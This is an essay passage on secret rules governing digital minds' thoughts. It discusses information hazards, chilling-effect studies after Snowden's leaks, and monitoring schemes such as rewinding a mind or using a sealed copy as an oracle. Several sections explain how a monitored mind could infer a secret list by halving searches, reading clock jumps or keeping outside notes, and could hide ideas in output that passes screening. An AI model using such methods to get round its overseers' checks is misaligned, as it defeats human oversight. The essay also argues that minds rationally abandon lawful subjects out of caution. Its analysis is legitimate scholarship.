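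Suppose the mind is developing a vaccine, and the rule forbids working out how the virus could change to escape it. If the regulator publishes the rule, the mind can stop when its work turns to that question. If the rule is secret, the mind finds out only after it has had the thought, if at all, so its only safe policy is to avoid whole subjects. For example, suppose it knows that one of 20 subjects is forbidden, each is worth one unit to it, and the penalty is 40. Entering any one of them has an expected penalty of 40/20 = 2, which is more than the subject is worth, so the mind gives up all 20 when a published rule would have made it give up only one. Secret limits on conduct can make it give up lawful activity in the same way.

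A daily verdict doesn't help the mind much. If it pursued 1,000 lines of thought on a day judged "forbidden", it could find the forbidden one with ten more verdicts by halving the list each time. But it would have to think the suspect thoughts again, and it would break the rule on about five of those ten days.

A mind that wants to obey a secret rule about its thoughts has to guess what the rule forbids, judge whether a plan comes too close to breaking it, and perhaps prepare an appeal. Any of this can break the rule, because it requires thoughts that may themselves be forbidden.

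Published rules have a milder form of this problem, since someone told not to think of a white bear has to think of one to understand the instruction. But a published rule can include an exception, such as permission to name a subject in order to avoid it, and the mind can read how far the exception goes. A regulator with a secret rule could publish the same exception and prove that the hidden predicate includes it. The mind could then safely list the subjects that the rule might cover. It still couldn't safely prepare a detailed defence of one line of thought, because the rule might forbid the details.

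The mind also cannot easily tell enforcement from a malfunction. Suppose software faults halt it on 2% of days and the regulator halts it for forbidden thoughts on another 1%. Two out of three halts are then due to faults, so if the mind avoids whatever it was thinking about before each halt, it will usually abandon a harmless subject, but if it ignores the halts, it will keep breaking the rule.

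The regulator could send a signed notice whenever the rule causes a halt, although each notice would also help anyone trying to learn the rule. The mind couldn't tell from the notice whether the fault was in its own thinking. Only a mind that knows the rule can recognise an unwanted thought that keeps coming back, report it and ask for a repair.

The mind suffers these losses before it has said anything. In *A thinker-based approach to freedom of speech*, Shiffrin (2011) objects that many theories of free speech consider only the speaker or only the listener, and she bases the protection of speech on people's interests as thinkers. In a response, *Seana Shiffrin's thinker-based theory of free speech*, Weinstein counts self-development and self-knowledge among these interests and calls them relatively uncontroversial.

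Shiffrin's theory concerns people, but a secret rule would damage the same interests in any mind that had them. A mind under a published rule knows which thoughts it avoids and why, but under a secret rule it may not know whether it dropped a subject out of boredom or out of a vague fear of the next verdict. In *Reply to critics*, Shiffrin considers why her theory wouldn't condemn every limit on freedom of thought, whether imposed by the state or by a private party. This matters to a mind on a rented machine because a private owner may impose the rule as a term of the lease.

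### Rules that give away what they forbid

The strongest case for secrecy concerns list rules that the regulator can't state without spreading the danger. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It can take several forms:

- A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
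- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs.
- An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points out an especially potent possibility, even one already in print. There are countless ways to do harm, and this spares an attacker much of the search.

For data hazards, a public description is usually enough for a mind to know what to avoid. For example, the rule "Do not work out the genetic sequence of a virus deadlier than smallpox" contains no sequence. Bostrom notes that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the Spanish flu virus are already public, so a rule that named them would at most draw attention to them.

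Idea hazards are much harder to handle. Suppose there is a simple trick for building a terrible weapon from ordinary goods. Nobody can give full notice of a rule against thinking of the trick without explaining the trick. To obey the rule, a mind has to recognise the trick when it is close to thinking of it, but doesn't have to produce it as an attacker would. Someone can know that a file contains a virus's genome without being able to write one, but anyone who can recognise the trick can probably use it.

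The regulator could instead publish a category that contains the trick, such as "weapons made from ordinary goods". Suppose a mind could pursue a million lines of thought, ten of them hazardous, and the published category contains all ten. An honest mind avoids the whole category, while an attacker tries the lines within it in random order.

| Lines of thought in the published category | Harmless lines an honest mind gives up | Attacker's average number of tries to find a hazard |
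|---|---|---|
| No category published | It can't tell what to avoid | About 91,000 |
| 100,000 | 99,990 | About 9,100 |
| 10,000 | 9,990 | About 910 |
| 100 | 90 | About 9 |

A narrower category burdens the honest mind less but helps the attacker more, because both use the same information. The remaining protection depends on how hard each try is. If testing a line of thought takes a year in a laboratory, 910 tries may be impractical, but a mind that can test one every second would finish in about 15 minutes.

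A category therefore gives enough notice if it is wide enough to hide the entries on the secret list and honest minds can do without everything in it. Weapon design may well qualify, but then the regulator could forbid the whole category publicly and wouldn't need a secret list. The hard cases are dangerous ideas within ordinary chemistry or medicine, where many honest minds need to think about closely related ideas. In these cases, full notice would defeat the purpose of the rule, and partial notice would prevent a lot of useful thinking.

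Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who discovers it may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A public commitment to a secret list of thoughts would likewise reveal that there is something to find. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

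He suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free thought may itself be an information hazard, since convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truth-seeking. A secret exception seems especially risky because outsiders couldn't see how far it had spread.

The argument from information hazards also supports rules about output better than rules about thought. Bostrom's definition concerns information that spreads or might spread. If a dangerous idea never leaves the mind, nobody else can use it, although he points out that people who have a good idea are tempted to share it. The regulator could therefore screen what leaves the machine and let the mind think what it likes. A mind could still hide the idea in output that passes the screen, so there is still some case for a rule about thought.

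Screening output wouldn't prevent mind crime either, because the harm happens in the thinking itself. But a rule against mind crime seems safe to publish. Nobody would learn anything dangerous from "Do not create a being that suffers", though a precise test for suffering might help someone who wanted to cause it.

Developers of current AI systems, whether or not those systems are minds, already combine public and unpublished rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. The companies also run classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for hazards such as help with biological weapons, but they generally don't publish the exact rules or cut-offs.

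### What people do when the boundary is unclear

Some of the best-known research on uncertain boundaries is about China. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) report that official punishment, prison and violence affect far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers, and ask what keeps the rest in line. Part of their answer is *control parables*, stories about people who went too far, which journalists and lawyers use to decide how to act when the limits are unclear. The stories are speculative, and some encourage risk-taking, but others make an action seem dangerous or even impossible.

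A mind under a secret rule would similarly hear that the regulator had suspended another mind and have to guess why. However, some of the journalists' caution presumably comes from how severe the punishments are, and this research can't show how they would behave under equally harsh but clear rules.

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles were legal to read throughout, and he chose them because they matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment", that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media.

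Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. He excluded the Hamas article from his main analysis because its readership soared during two wars in Gaza. Monthly views of the remaining 47 articles immediately dropped by about 694,000, or just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the leaks, and fell by about 26,000 each month afterward.

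Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, so Penney attributes about ten percentage points of the drop to a chilling effect. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only 2%.

The comparison with articles on domestic security agencies is less clear. In one analysis, their page views fell by 19%, compared with 26% for the terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns, though the 19% drop could be due to chance. Correcting for each month's dependence on the previous one changed the drops to 7% and 25%. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their answers averaged 2.62, below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

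The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired a statistician to rebut it. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, says that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks. The Boston Marathon bombing that April probably sent readers to articles such as the one on car bombs. Salzberg also found that views regularly dip in summer, when students are away.

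Penney's figures left out mobile views, whose share of Wikipedia's traffic grew from about 12% to 32% over the period. Salzberg made a rough adjustment for this and extended the data to 2018. He found no long-term decline, and views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. Penney replied that a break in June fits the data better than a break in a neighbouring month. Salzberg answered that no model with a single break fits.

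Salzberg was working for the defendant, but his point about the April peak is serious. Mobile use grew gradually, so it could explain part of the later decline but not a sudden drop. The data are compatible with a modest chilling effect in the summer of 2013 but give little support to a permanent one.

Other studies that Penney describes also point to small or brief effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found 5% fewer Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms after the leaks, although Salzberg notes that the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in a version of their analysis with more variables. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor, and found an initial change in behaviour that "faded quickly". In an experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform,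 though the participants may have been unusually inclined to conform anyway.

None of these studies compares a secret rule with a published one. The Wikipedia readers were reacting to news that the government might be watching them, and no law forbade what they read. Under a zero-knowledge check, the regulator forbids some thoughts but doesn't see what the mind is thinking. If fear of being watched caused the drop in reading, the check might avoid much of that effect. The research on China is more relevant to unclear rules but doesn't measure how much lawful activity people give up.

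Evidence from humans may understate the effect on a mind, because someone who stops reading about terrorism can still think about it in private, whereas everything the mind thinks is recorded in its trace. It may also overstate the effect. Journalists have to rely on rumours about why a colleague got into trouble, but copies of a mind can exchange exact records of what they were thinking before each verdict, and may soon clear up much of the uncertainty. A mind might also feel no fear, but it could still be overcautious, since the calculation about the 20 subjects depends only on how likely the possible outcomes are and how bad they would be.

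### A mind that the regulator rewinds

Suppose the regulator imposes no penalties. Instead, a program in sealed hardware holds the secret list of forbidden thoughts and monitors the mind. Whenever the mind comes near a listed thought, the program halts it and restores a copy saved ten minutes earlier, which has no memory of those ten minutes. The mind never breaks the rule and is never punished, so it might seem unnecessary to tell it what the rule is.

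However, a digital mind that restarts from the same state with the same inputs may well think the same thing again. The program has to change something, such as the random numbers that influence the mind's choices. It then reruns the ten minutes until none of the mind's thoughts are on the list.

This can distort what the mind believes. Suppose a client asks it whether a vaccine is safe, and that it would be equally likely to answer "safe" or "unsafe" without interference. Arguments that end in "unsafe" deal with how the vaccine could fail, so suppose 90% of them pass near a listed thought, compared with 10% of the arguments that end in "safe". Out of 100 runs, 5 reach "unsafe" and 45 reach "safe" without interruption. The program discards the other 50, so the mind answers "safe" nine times out of ten and remembers only an ordinary train of thought.

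A published rule with the same rewinding would distort the mind's answers just as much. But a mind that knew the rule could see that it blocks arguments about vaccine failure and advise the client to ask somebody else. Secrecy prevents the mind from correcting for the bias or warning anyone about it.

After a rewind, the mind might notice that the clock had jumped ahead by ten minutes. It could infer from each jump that it had just had a forbidden thought, and if it kept notes on another machine, it could work out which thoughts were forbidden. To stop this, the regulator would have to falsify the clock and intercept the notes, which would deceive the mind about its own past. The regulator could instead tell the mind after each rewind that a rule had interfered and that its conclusions from that hour may be unreliable. This would reveal a little about the list, but it would let the mind tell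 its client how far to trust the answer.

### A copy that knows the rule

Suppose the regulator makes a copy of the mind, tells the copy the rule and keeps the copy in a sealed environment. Before the mind starts a line of thought, even one that would take a year, it can describe the idea to the copy, which answers only "permitted" or "not permitted". The mind has good reason to trust these answers, because the copy started with the same values and judgment. Unlike a list of hashes, the copy can interpret a rough description.

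It is hard to decide how detailed the questions should be. Suppose one line of thought in a million is on the list, and the mind may ask about subjects of any size. The copy answers "not permitted" if a subject contains the listed thought. The mind can then find the thought with 20 questions by halving the subject each time, because 2^20 is just over a million. A list that was safe against guessing becomes almost as easy to find as a threshold. If the copy accepts only precise questions, the mind can't ask in time, because it has to think a thought before it can describe it precisely.

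The regulator could allow only questions about a fixed set of subjects, each containing 10,000 lines of thought. The subjects couldn't overlap, because the mind could combine answers about overlapping subjects to narrow the search. With a hundred subjects, the mind would have to ask about them one at a time, but it would need at most 99 questions to find the one containing the forbidden thought, so the regulator might as well have published that subject as a category.

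The two permitted answers also give the mind no reasons. If the list contained political opinions, the copy would know that the rule was indecent but would have to keep enforcing it. A third answer, "I refuse to advise on this rule", would let it object without revealing any entry on the list. Its willingness to serve would then be some evidence that the rule is decent, as long as the regulator can't alter the copy or replace it with a more obliging one. Attestation from the sealed hardware could help show that the regulator had added the rule and changed nothing else.

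The copy bears most of the burden of this arrangement. It has to think the forbidden thoughts to recognise them, so it needs an exemption, and it can't leave or speak freely while the list is secret. Its confinement is permanent if the hazards never expire. Its judgment may also drift away from the original's after months of this work. The regulator could make a fresh copy every week, but it would then have to confine the old copies, erase what they know or end them. If the copies are minds with interests of their own, treating them this way may be a worse wrong than leaving the original without notice.
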